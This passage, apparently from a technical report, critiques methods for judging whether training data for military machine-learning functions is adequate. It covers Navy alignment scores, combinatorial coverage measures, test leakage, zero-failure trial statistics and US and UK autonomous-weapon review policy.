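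An attribute can also be decisive but rare. Suppose that friendly aircraft answer a coded radio challenge and that few aircraft near the ship are friendly. An answer rules out firing, so experts might rank it as the most important attribute. To score well, the training set would then have to include such answers more often than any other attribute, which would overstate the share of friendly aircraft near the ship. Keeping the realistic proportion would lower the score.

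Nagy nearly removes this conflict in another passage, which defines an attribute as primary if the function is likely to receive it often during deployment. The alignment test then measures whether the training set resembles what the function will receive in the field, which is worth checking. But "primary" no longer indicates importance for safety, so the developer needs a second list of the attributes that matter for safety.

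### When the experts are wrong

Subject experts or the engineers who designed the simulation rank the attributes by importance. If their ranking is wrong and the simulation follows it, the alignment score will still be perfect. For simulated data, a high score mostly confirms that the generator followed the ranking it was given.

Developers could check the ranking after training by removing each attribute in turn from the test data and measuring how much worse the function performs. For the six radar contacts, removing speed reduces the number of correct answers by one and removing height doesn't reduce it, so an expert who had ranked height above speed would have reason to reconsider.

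The removal check can mislead when attributes overlap. If the function receives both speed and Doppler shift, removing either one may barely affect its performance, so both will look unimportant. Engineers would have to remove the two together to see their combined effect. Overlapping attributes distort the ranking as well as the ratios, which is another reason to take Nagy's independence condition seriously.

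### How favouring normal conditions can starve dangerous ones

Nagy's guidelines give the most instances to primary attributes, and so to normal conditions, because simulation time is limited and realistic recordings of faults are hard to find. However, the function may already perform well in normal conditions, so the extra instances may be more useful for other conditions.

Suppose the function follows the earlier learning curve, 2% + 100%/√*n*, separately in each condition. The developers have 6,400 instances with the primary attributes present and 100 in which the function must rely on backups. They have time for 1,000 more simulations.

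| Where the 1,000 simulations go | Error before | Error after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary attributes present | 3.25% | 3.16% | 0.09 points |
| Backups only | 12% | 5.0% | 7 points |

If the function needs its backups in 5% of missions, using the simulations for those cases reduces the overall error by about 0.35 points, compared with 0.08 for the normal cases. Simulating the backup cases remains the better choice as long as they make up more than about 1.2% of missions. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If errors are more dangerous when sensors have failed, the argument for simulating the backup cases is stronger.

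The numbers are invented, and a function may apply some of what it learns in normal conditions to the others. But the example shows that developers cannot decide how to divide the data from a rule about which group should be larger. They need to know how the error changes in each condition.

By contrast, the University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, part of its guidance on assuring autonomous systems, calls for sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios in the defined environment, so low priority is no reason to leave out a rare scenario. Nagy also advises planning for extreme as well as normal cases, but the measurements do not ensure this, since a training set with no extreme values could have a perfect alignment score and a green matrix.

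### Combinations that the scores miss

The alignment test counts each attribute separately, so it cannot distinguish training sets that combine the same attributes differently. Suppose a function uses a radar reading and a camera reading, and each is missing from 10% of the instances in two training sets. The readings are never missing together in the first set and always missing together in the second. Both sets get the same alignment score, but only the second prepares the function to work when both readings are missing.

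The ratio matrix can sometimes detect whether radar and camera fail together. If they are the only primary attributes, and engineers count instances with at least one of them, δ is 1.0 when they never fail together and 0.9 when they always do. With five primary attributes, the difference would usually disappear because at least one of the other three would still be present.

*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues) compares data sets by the combinations they cover and illustrates how the differences can help predict a model's performance on another data set. The Navy measurements lack this link to performance.

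### Use since 2021

The two measurements became tasks 5 and 6 of the fourteen level-of-rigor tasks that the Navy engineers wrote for learned functions. Nagy sorts the tasks into five levels of confidence in the slides, from "highly confident" to "minimally confident", and recommends both measurements at every level except the lowest.

The recommendation is weaker below the top level. In Nagy's procedure, engineers write down the rankings and colour the grid during the requirements stage, but calculate the scores during the review of the algorithm's code. Only the top level includes the measurements in that review, so developers at the next three levels would state their priorities without a recommended step for calculating how well the data match them.

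Another task partly fills this gap. All four levels include tables that set out, for each class, the required percentage of instances with primary, secondary and tertiary attributes. The developer fills in matching tables with the actual percentages, and reviewers compare the two within an agreed tolerance. This comparison is simpler than the alignment score and easier to interpret. For example, if 30% of instances must have secondary attributes, plus or minus five points, a training set with 12% clearly falls short.

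Nagy later helped to connect the level-of-rigor approach with AMLAS, a wider method for building a structured argument that a learned function is safe. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining level-of-rigor tasks with AMLAS so that commanders can ask whether the current environment lies within the training distribution and whether weak rigor undermines any part of the safety argument. The slides present no experiment on the alignment test or the ratio matrix, and nobody else appears to have published one.

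### Do the scores predict performance?

Nagy writes that the sandbox "proved that quality and quantity of training data can be assessed". It showed that engineers can calculate the scores for a realistic set of attributes, but it did not show that a higher score leads to fewer errors, and neither of Nagy's papers reports success rates for functions trained on sets with different scores. The 2022 paper includes a table for success rates with different mixtures of primary and secondary attributes, but Nagy fills it with letters that stand for future requirements.

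A suitable experiment would be inexpensive because the sandbox generates its own data. Engineers could produce, say, thirty training sets of 15,000 instances with different alignment scores and ratios, train the same algorithm on each, and test every version on one fixed set that includes broken links and silent sensors. They would need to repeat the training with several random seeds, since two functions trained on the same data can behave differently. If the scores were useful predictors, functions trained on higher-scoring sets would make fewer mistakes, particularly when sensors failed.

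Sonar researchers have done a similar experiment with a different property of the training set. In *Utility of Modeling and Simulation in Data Starved Scenarios*, Park, Williams and colleagues trained underwater target recognisers on different mixtures of simulated and field data, then tested them on unseen field data. The simulated data helped most when field data were scarce, and developers can use this finding to decide when simulation is worth the effort. A developer who raises an alignment score from 80% to 90% has no comparable evidence that the function will make fewer mistakes.

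## Measuring which conditions the training data covers

Researchers at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have developed a measure that counts combinations of conditions, which the Navy's alignment score misses. They have also compared their measure with the error rates of trained models.

### Writing down the conditions of use

Engineers first list the conditions in the operational environment that might affect how well the function works, called *factors*, and the values each factor can take. A factor describes the circumstances of a recording, such as the seabed or the weather, and need not be an input to the function. Engineers divide a continuous factor, such as depth, into ranges called bins.

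Picard and colleagues give this work to three experts. For a mine detector, the three might be an officer who knows where the navy will search, a sonar engineer who knows what distorts an echo, and a machine-learning engineer who keeps the training and test recordings separate.

Some of the most detailed examples come from aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to show that their data covers the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) did this for aircraft collision-avoidance software. They divided the height difference between two aircraft into 100 bins, one aircraft's climb rate into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. Those three factors alone give 192,000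 combinations.

Many of the combinations cannot lead to a collision. For example, two aircraft that will pass each other in a few seconds cannot collide if their heights differ greatly. Removing such cases cut the number of combinations by roughly 60%. Stefani and colleagues then require at least one data point in every remaining combination, and developers simulate any that are missing. Naval engineers could use the physics of underwater sound to exclude combinations in the same way, but physics cannot rule out much of what an enemy might do.

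### Why pairs and triples matter

Covering every full combination soon becomes impractical. Ten factors with three values each have 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, full combinations, but only 405 pairs of values and 3,240 triples. A single recording covers 45 of the pairs.

Software testers often test only combinations of two or three input parameters. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, with progressively fewer caused by three or more. Those studies concern conventional software, so the pattern may not hold for learned functions.

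Accidents with automated cars suggest that combinations matter there too. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, describes a two-factor failure in which a camera did not recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In another case, the car's shifting angle, the rain and the direction of the sun caused sensors to miss street signs, lane markings and pedestrians. A training set could contain thousands of white trucks and thousands of bright skies but no white truck against a bright sky.

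Two accidents cannot show how common such failures are, but there is a general reason to expect them. Lanus and Freeman point out in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025) that machine learning generally isn't needed for a task that one feature could settle.

### Combinatorial coverage

*Combinatorial coverage* is the share of all possible combinations of a given size that appear in a data set. If *t* is the number of factors in each combination, *U*<sub>*t*</sub> the set of all valid combinations of that size, and *D*<sub>*t*</sub> the set of those that appear in the data, then

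coverage = |*D*<sub>*t*</sub>| / |*U*<sub>*t*</sub>|,

where the vertical bars mean "the number of items in".

Suppose that a navy describes its search areas by three seabeds (sand, mud and rock), two depths and two sea states. There are six pairs of seabed and depth, six of seabed and sea state, and four of depth and sea state, which makes 16. The navy has surveyed rock only in shallow water on calm days:

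| | Shallow | Deep | Calm | Rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sand** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Mud** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Rock** | yes | **no** | yes | **no** |
| **Calm** | yes | yes | | |
| **Rough** | yes | yes | | |

The training set covers 14 of the 16 pairs, or 87.5%. It can contain at most 9 of the 12 triples, or 75%, because three of the four triples with rock are missing.

Five images are enough to reach 87.5% pair coverage: sand in shallow, calm water; sand in deep, rough water; mud in shallow, rough water; mud in deep, calm water; and rock in shallow, calm water. Nobody would trust a detector trained on only five images, but they give the same pair coverage as 50,000 images of the same conditions.

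### How the destination changes the result

A navy usually wants to know whether the data suits the place where it will send the detector. The *set difference* is the share of combinations in the deployment data that the training data lacks. If *T*<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of combinations at the destination and *S*<sub>*t*</sub> the set in the training data, then

set difference = |*T*<sub>*t*</sub> \ *S*<sub>*t*</sub>| / |*T*<sub>*t*</sub>|,

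where the backslash means "without the members of". Here are the results for the same training set and four destinations, all of which have both calm and rough days:

| Destination | Pairs that occur there | Pairs missing from training | Set difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow sandy bay | 5 | none | 0% |
| Shallow rocky coast | 5 | rock with rough sea | 20% |
| Deep rocky channel | 5 | rock with rough sea, rock with deep water | 40% |
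| A region with all the conditions | 16 | rock with rough sea, rock with deep water | 12.5% |

The set difference percentage can differ from the share of images affected. In the deep channel, the set difference is only 40%, but every image shows rock in deep water, a pair missing from the training set. A reviewer therefore needs the list of missing pairs and an estimate of how often each will occur.

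*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describes how a commander might use a coverage measurement when a model trained in the desert has to work in the Arctic. If the training data covers the new conditions well enough, the commander uses the model. Otherwise, the options are to choose another model, alert a human overseer whenever the system meets conditions the data doesn't cover, or collect data on those conditions and retrain.

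### Aircraft over California

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced the set difference and illustrated it with satellite images of California. *ATTL*, by Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, describes the experiment more fully. A network had to decide whether a 20-by-20-pixel image contained an aircraft. The only recorded factor was the region, so the researchers calculated twelve more from the pixels: the average and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They divided each of the twelve into three bins and paired each bin with each of the two labels, "plane" and "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs.

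| | Southern California | Northern California |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs covered | 60 of 72 (83%) | 67 of 72 (93%) |
| Pairs that the other region's images lack | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

A network trained on the southern images was 98% accurate on southern images and 92.19% accurate on northern ones, so its error rate roughly quadrupled. A network trained on the northern images lost no accuracy on southern images, although it had half as many training examples.

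The set difference was larger in the direction in which accuracy fell. But this result comes from only one pair of regions, and a measure unrelated to performance would have had an even chance of producing it.

Ahamed and colleagues then used the set difference to choose new training data. They took northern images that contained combinations of three to five factors absent from the south, added them to the southern training set and retrained the network. For comparison, they instead added the same number of randomly chosen northern images.

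| Northern images added | Accuracy, chosen by coverage | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 240 | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| 395 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 758 | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| 879 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

The network scored higher after retraining on 395 images chosen by coverage than on 879 random ones, but this result may overstate the benefit of choosing by coverage. The researchers tested each network on the northern images they had not added, so choosing images with unfamiliar combinations also removed the hardest cases from the test. If the network retrained on 395 random images would misclassify about 47% of the 395 chosen ones, the easier test would explain the whole difference between the two networks retrained on 395 images. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets differ and suggest leaving some unfamiliar images in the test.

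### Covered but not learned

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) tests the measure over a wider range of conditions. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it uses, and which of 25 regions it falls in on a map built from a second network's internal representation of the images.

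| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the rotated images that training lacks | Pairs in training that the rotated images lack | Accuracy on images with every pair covered | Accuracy on images with an uncovered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
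| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

Images with an uncovered pair were harder to classify at every angle, so coverage is a good way to find difficult test cases. Coverage was a much less reliable sign that the network was safe to use. At 90 degrees, more than two thirds of the images contained only pairs that the training set covered, but the network classified only 21% of those images correctly.

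The share of deployment pairs missing from training, which a safety reviewer would naturally calculate, stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily as accuracy fell, but it would be a strange safety measure because it can be high even when the training data covers every deployment condition. For example, the training data covers everything in the shallow sandy bay, yet 9 of the 14 training pairs (64%) are missing from the bay because it has no mud, rock or deep water.

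When Cody and colleagues left out the map, the correlation with errors disappeared, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or its ink. A navy could make the same mistake if it recorded seabed and depth but not the sonar's viewing direction.

Retraining worked less well than in California. Adding only images with uncovered pairs did not improve the network, and mixing them into a random sample produced a worse network than adding the random sample alone. Sampling more widely from the regions of the map that contained such images helped. Cody and colleagues suggest that the uncovered images were isolated oddities, and that fitting them distorted how the network handled ordinary digits.

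In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used six public data sets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They calculated how many training combinations were missing from the correctly classified test examples and how many from the misclassified ones, and found a difference in nearly every case. Part of that difference probably comes from group size. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has nine times as many correct answers as mistakes, and the smaller group will lack more combinations even if the mistakes are random. The only case with almost no difference was a classifier with 48% accuracy, where the two groups were about the same size.

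### Finding the factors that matter

Coverage can mislead if the list of factors leaves out an important one or includes many that make no difference. Lanus, Lee and Freeman tested five factors on RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. They trained networks from scratch on sets that excluded particular conditions, keeping set size and training method constant, and compared results on test images with and without those conditions.

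Image resolution, landscape type and hour of day all affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. Season affected only the share found, and the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.038) because it was one of fifteen comparisons, and chance alone would put one in twenty below 0.05. The satellite's viewing angle had no detectable effect, although viewing angle had a large effect in the Air Force laboratory's radar tests. Each sensor and task therefore needs its own experiment. For the seabed example, leaving out each of the 16 pairs in turn would mean training 16 networks, or several times as many to allow for random variation between training runs.

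### How many examples count as coverage

Counting a combination as covered after one appearance makes sense for conventional software, where many faults occur every time the inputs that trigger them do. Learned functions depend on repetition, so Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often each combination occurred and tested how uneven frequencies affected several standard algorithms on one public data set. Uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. The usual measures of which features a model relies on did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it.

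A minimum count for each combination would still rule out the five-image training set. The minimum should apply to independent recordings, because many similar frames from one sonar pass provide only as much information as a few independent ones. Meeting the minimum would not show that the function had learned the condition, and the 2025 results do not show how many recordings would be enough.

### Distances between distributions

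Other methods compare the proportions in the data with the proportions that engineers expect in use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, do this for one factor at a time with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)],

where *P*(*x*) is the planned share of bin *x*, *Q*(*x*) is its share of the data, and the sum runs over all the bins. The result is zero when the two distributions match. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, values from 0.05 to 0.15 as good, and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. These are guide values of their own and not regulatory limits.

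They considered the chi-squared test, which European guidance mentions, but found it unsuitable for large data sets. Suppose a plan calls for equal numbers of calm and rough days, and 50.5% of the recordings are from calm days. With 10,000 recordings, the test statistic is 1, well below the usual limit of 3.84, so the data passes. With a million recordings in the same proportions, the statistic is 100 and the data fails. The divergence is the same in both cases and very close to zero.

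A small divergence can hide a missing condition. If a navy expects sea ice in 1% of its operations and its training data contains none, the divergence formula gives infinity. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by treating an empty bin as if it held a millionth of the data. The divergence is then about 0.08, which counts as good. A coverage check would immediately show that the data contains no sea ice.

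Comparing one factor at a time misses combinations of factors, as the alignment score does, so Stefani and colleagues check combinations separately. They do this after correcting the proportions, because adding data to correct them also changes which combinations are present.

### Distances inside a model

Engineers can also compare images without listing any factors. A pretrained network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from its internal representation, and similar images should have similar embeddings. The toolkit DataEval uses embeddings to find images with too few close neighbours. DataEval's *Coverage* gives the example of a collection with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. A check of the recorded factors would probably miss this shortage, but the beach images would stand out in a comparison of embeddings because few others resemble them.

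By default, the method flags the most isolated 1% of images, however good or bad the training set is. The number flagged therefore cannot serve as a pass mark, but the flagged images are still useful as a list to inspect.

The method also can't flag a condition that is completely absent. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* describes vehicle images from city, suburban and rural areas, all taken in daylight with the same sensor and in similar weather. Each area may have plenty of images, with no isolated ones to suggest that night is missing. DataEval also measures how many of the embedding's dimensions the images effectively use. A low score suggests that the images are too alike, but it doesn't identify the missing condition.

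These measures also depend on the network that produces the embeddings. A network trained on everyday photographs may place two sonar images close together because they have similar texture, even if one shows the shadow of a mine and the other the shadow of a rock.

In the California study, Ahamed and colleagues also tested a method based on distances, which compared features from the early layers of the southern network to find northern images with no close match in the south. They retrained on those images and on the southern images that did have a match, then trained further on more northern images. The best accuracy was 96.2%, with about 2,090 northern images in total, while selection by coverage reached 96.5% with 395. The comparison favours coverage, but the two methods also differed in their training procedures, their test images and how much of the southern data they kept.

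A navy can best combine the two approaches during data collection. Surveyors can easily record the seabed, depth, sea state and viewing direction at sea, but may be unable to reconstruct them years later. Analysts can then use embeddings to find unusual recordings. If many of these share a condition that nobody noted, such as a layer of cold water, engineers can add it to the list of factors before the next survey.

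## Testing the trained model and reviewing the evidence before fielding

A training set can cover every condition on an engineer's list and still produce a function that makes mistakes, as the rotated digits showed. Developers therefore have to test the finished function as well as inspect its training data. How much they can learn from a test depends on where the test examples came from.

### Held-out data and leakage

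Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. The learning procedure adjusts the function using the *training* examples. Developers then compare versions on the *validation* examples and set aside the *test* examples until they have chosen a final version. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, which is testing done while a system is still being developed, gives 10% to 30% as the typical share to set aside.

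When examples are scarce, developers often use *k-fold cross-validation*. With 8,000 images and five folds, they train on 6,400 images, check the result on the other 1,600, and repeat this five times so that each image is used once for checking. Each image also helps train the other four versions, so the method cannot replace a separate test set. Nagy's 2022 paper is inconsistent about this, because it calls for test data that no developer has seen but also suggests measuring success rates on a test set taken from cross-validation.

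*Leakage* occurs when information from the test examples reaches the training process. Suppose developers pick test frames at random from a few long sonar passes, so that half the test frames have near-copies in the training set. If the function is correct on 99% of the near-copies and 80% of the unfamiliar frames, it will score 89.5% in the test but 80% on a new survey. Developers can prevent this by assigning all the frames from each pass to either the training set or the test set.

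The order in which developers prepare the data also affects how reliable the test is. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists five steps: clean, transform, normalise, augment and partition. Developers who follow that order will make altered copies of their images before they set any aside for testing. If they make four copies of each image and then pick 20% of all the images at random for testing, a test image has a 99.8% chance of having at least one other version of itself in the training set. It is safer to divide the originals first and augment only the training share.

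Even a test set without leakage can share the gaps in the training set. Nagy's procedure picks test examples at random from the same pool as the training examples, so if the pool contains no slow drones, neither set will. The "independent test datasets" that the guidebook recommends are also portions of the held-back data, and are independent only in that an outside organisation uses them. A more demanding test would use recordings from another season or sea area, made by a different crew. The Air Force laboratory's radar model was 99% accurate in matched conditions but 48% accurate against a more cluttered background, and a test set from the original pool would have shown only the 99%.

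### The steeple, the hospital and the missile launcher

Nagy and Miller imagine a recogniser that must distinguish a medium-range missile launcher from a church steeple and a hospital tower. They write that learned recognisers often reach 90% accuracy, which is fine for software that recommends shoes but not for a weapon. They take this figure to mean a 10% likelihood that the weapon would target the church or the hospital.

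The accuracy figure alone does not settle that. Suppose testers show two recognisers 100 pictures of each object, and each makes 30 mistakes:

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers mistaken for a steeple or tower | 30 | 0 |
| Steeples mistaken for a launcher | 0 | 15 |
| Hospital towers mistaken for a launcher | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Recogniser A lets some launchers escape, but in the test it made no mistake that would endanger a church or hospital. Recogniser B is much more dangerous than it appears from the 10% figure. In a city with two launchers and 200 steeples and hospital towers, it would mark both launchers and about 30 of the buildings as launchers, so 94% of the objects it marked would be buildings. A reviewer needs the full table of true and predicted classes (a *confusion matrix*) and an estimate of how common each object is where the weapon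 will be used.

A contract can lead developers to favour either recogniser. In the Department of Defense's example, a contractor's payment depends on its detector catching every chemical attack. Training will then penalise missed attacks heavily, and the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. A contract that rewarded only the share of launchers found would similarly favour recogniser B. The department therefore wants testers to find out which measure the developers are trying to maximise.

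### How many trials without a failure

When testers see no failures, the failure rate they can rule out depends on how many trials they ran. If a function fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After that many trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. If one trial fails, the number of trials they need to make the same claim rises by more than half.

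| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Firing 29 live missiles without a failure shows only that fewer than one in ten will fail. A good weapon can also fail a zero-failure test. A function that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than a requirement of one in 1,000, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

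The rule holds only if the trials are independent and match actual use. Three thousand frames from six sonar passes do not count as 3,000 trials, because frames from one pass resemble each other. Even 3,000 independent trials do not test the function in fog if they all take place in clear weather. If one mission in ten will be in fog, the function might fail on all of those missions, so the trials rule out only an overall failure rate above about 10%.

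Repeated attempts also make a passed test weaker evidence. A function that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-trial test without a failure. If developers train 20 such functions and test each one this way, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A reviewer should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

Nobody can run three million live trials of a weapon, so programmes use simulation. According to the Department of Defense, the most faithful simulations run the weapon's actual software in real time and feed it simulated sensor readings. But the simulated behaviour can be wrong if the simulation leaves out a feature of the real environment, and learned functions may react to details that people and ordinary software ignore. Three million simulated runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of one in a million only inside the simulation.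 If the simulation omits a condition that occurs in one mission in 10,000, the runs cannot support a claim that the real failure rate is much below one in 10,000.

### Searching for the worst case

Random trials measure how often a function fails under typical conditions, and may miss a rare condition in which it fails badly. Test engineers traditionally address this by choosing a grid of conditions and assuming that performance changes smoothly between them. The assumption works for most physical systems, and engineers can usually tell from physics or experience where it doesn't. They know, for example, that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound.

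No comparable theory predicts where a learned function's performance will change abruptly. A recogniser might work at ranges of two and three kilometres but fail at 2.4. The Department of Defense concludes that grid methods tend to make learned functions look more predictable than they are, and recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. To test worst-case performance, testers can use a program that searches for failures by choosing each new test based on earlier results.

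This kind of search finds failures but does not show how common they are, because it deliberately seeks them out. Its results therefore cannot be used in the 3/*p* calculation. They can still show an engineer what to fix and reveal weaknesses that an enemy would also look for. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove a limit on a function's error, but the department describes their use on learned functions as largely a research area.

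### The Navy's level-of-rigor tasks

A safety board sees tests of this kind only if someone has required them. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards recorded several questions from NOSSA, the Navy's ordnance safety authority, including how a programme should present data and numbers on a learned function to the board. The fourteen tasks from the sandbox work are a partial answer. In the slides, Nagy assigns them to five stages of development: requirements (1), architecture (2), algorithm design (3), algorithm code (4), and test and evaluation (5).

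| Task | What developers do | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Decide whether the function needs special treatment, then justify using a learned function and giving it autonomy | 1 |
| 4 | Discuss good practice for development | 1, 2, 5 |
| 5 and 6 | Calculate the two training-set scores | 1, 2, 4 |
| 7 | Discuss how to generate or collect the data | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | Reserve test data | 1, 5 |
| 9 | Fill in tables on missing and sparse data | 1, 3, 5 |
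| 10 | Produce a confusion matrix | 3, 5 |
| 11 | Plot detections against errors at different thresholds | 3, 4, 5 |
| 12 | Balance underfitting against overfitting | 3 |
| 13 | Analyse hazards within the subsystem | 3, 4, 5 |
| 14 | Discuss good practice for the algorithm | 3, 4, 5 |

Part of the hazard analysis in task 13 links specific faults in the ship's equipment to specific gaps in the training data. Developers trace each message or database query that feeds the function and consider what would happen if it arrived corrupted. They then decide whether the training set needs examples of that corruption, whether they can find or simulate enough of them, and whether the simulated ones would resemble the real fault.

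Only the top two of Nagy's five confidence levels use all fourteen tasks. The third level, which Nagy labels "confident", leaves out the design and code stages, which include the hazard analysis. At the lowest level, developers carry out only the first four tasks, during the requirements stage. For a weapon that could kill the wrong people, any level below the second would be hard to defend unless the programme analysed the hazards separately under the ordinary safety standard.

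The tasks also differ in how firmly they constrain a developer. A reviewer can compare the numbers in a confusion matrix with a requirement. But three of the fourteen tasks are discussions of good practice, which a developer can complete without changing anything.

### The AI Development Plan

Nagy's 2022 paper turns the first nine tasks into the *AI Development Plan*, a document the government could require from a contractor. The plan has five parts: a justification for using a learned function, a report on good practice, the training-set measurements, a report on readiness for testing, and the tables on missing and sparse data.

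Several of its questions are about where the data came from. The developer must state whether the examples are recorded, simulated or a mixture, why those sources are valid, and whether there are enough examples for an algorithm of that complexity. If the data relies on intelligence reports, the developer must name the sources and say how reliable they are. The developer must also state how many operational scenarios it wrote and then translated into data requirements.

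Two other questions in the plan are whether an outside party will review the training, validation and test data, and whether one will compare the function's success rate with those of similar functions in industry. Both end with "Why or why not?", so a developer may answer no and give a reason. An independent review can find errors that the developer's own tests would repeat, such as mines that the same analysts labelled as clutter in both the training and test sets. The government should therefore make this review compulsory wherever a mistake could be catastrophic.

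Nagy suggests using a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, to record who handled the test data and when, and to show that nobody has tampered with it. The record would help expose leakage by showing whether a developer had opened the test set, but it would not reveal labels that were wrong when entered. A navy that controls its own test facility could probably get the same protection from an ordinary signed log with restricted access.

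None of this can be done unless the government has the right to see the data. The Department of Defense warns that traditional contracts may not give it access to a contractor's training data or to important features of the model. Without that access, testers can only give the complete system inputs and watch what it does. The programme office has to negotiate access before it signs the contract, which is usually before safety reviewers become involved.

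### What the Pentagon requires of datasets

The Department of Defense's guidebook is advisory, but the rule behind it, Instruction 5000.61 of 2024, is binding. The instruction requires that models, simulations and their associated data be verified and validated throughout their lives and accredited for a specific intended use. Engineers wrote such rules with simulations in mind, but the guidebook applies this one to learned models and to the data used to train, validate and test them.

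*Verification* checks whether the data is suitable for training a function. The labels must be correct, the formats and units consistent, and the examples numerous enough and free from sabotage. *Validation* checks whether the data suits the mission. The data must cover the conditions the weapon will meet, include every category that matters, and reflect how often situations occur and which ones occur together. *Accreditation* is an official's decision to accept the data for a particular purpose. A set of well-labelled sonar images from the Baltic could pass verification and be accredited for a mine detector there, but it would still need validation for the Strait of Hormuz.

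The guidebook recommends that developers supply a *data card*, a short record of where the data came from, when and why it was collected, how developers altered it, and its known weaknesses. Testers can use the card to decide what to examine. If developers filled in many missing values with estimates, for instance, testers should check that the completed data still resembles the operational environment. To compare synthetic data with real data, the guidebook suggests *principal components analysis*, which finds the combinations of attributes that vary most. If the main combinations differ greatly between the two, the simulation is probably flawed.

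The rule is weaker in practice than in writing, because when the guidebook came out in February 2025, the department had issued no official guidance on how to comply with the instruction for training data and had left the details to the individual services. The guidebook sets no minimum coverage or maximum error rate. It predicts that testers will insist on accrediting the independent test data themselves, which would at least keep that decision away from the developer.

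The British equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published the first part in November 2024. It is a directive that the ministry's organisations must follow, whereas the American guidebook is optional. It also makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Like the American instruction, it gives reviewers no numerical threshold for an adequate training set.

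### Autonomous-weapon reviews and the changes of 2026

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. The guidebook describes two further reviews for autonomous weapons. Before formal development, a panel checks that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and that the programme has plans for realistic tests that include possible enemy action. Before fielding, a second review checks that the testing was adequate and complete.

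According to the guidebook, reviewers need to establish that objects or environments that are too common or too rare in the training data do not create an unacceptable risk of unintended attacks. For the steeple recogniser, they would have to ask how many churches the training set contained and which countries they came from.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and no updated directive appears to have come out since. The memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

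Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed in a letter to the defence secretary (Gallego, 2026). He warned that an update that weakened safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops or civilians, and asked what would offset the risk if the new rules shortened testing. The memorandum's aims include adapting commercial and open-source AI, whose training data the government may be unable to inspect.

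Part of the dispute is over which systems the directive covers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, though the directive has its own definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating those definitions, while CSIS wants them to cover the whole chain of software from finding a target to striking it. Under a narrower definition, a recogniser on a separate computer that passes targets to a weapon might escape the weapon's review, and its training data might go unexamined there.

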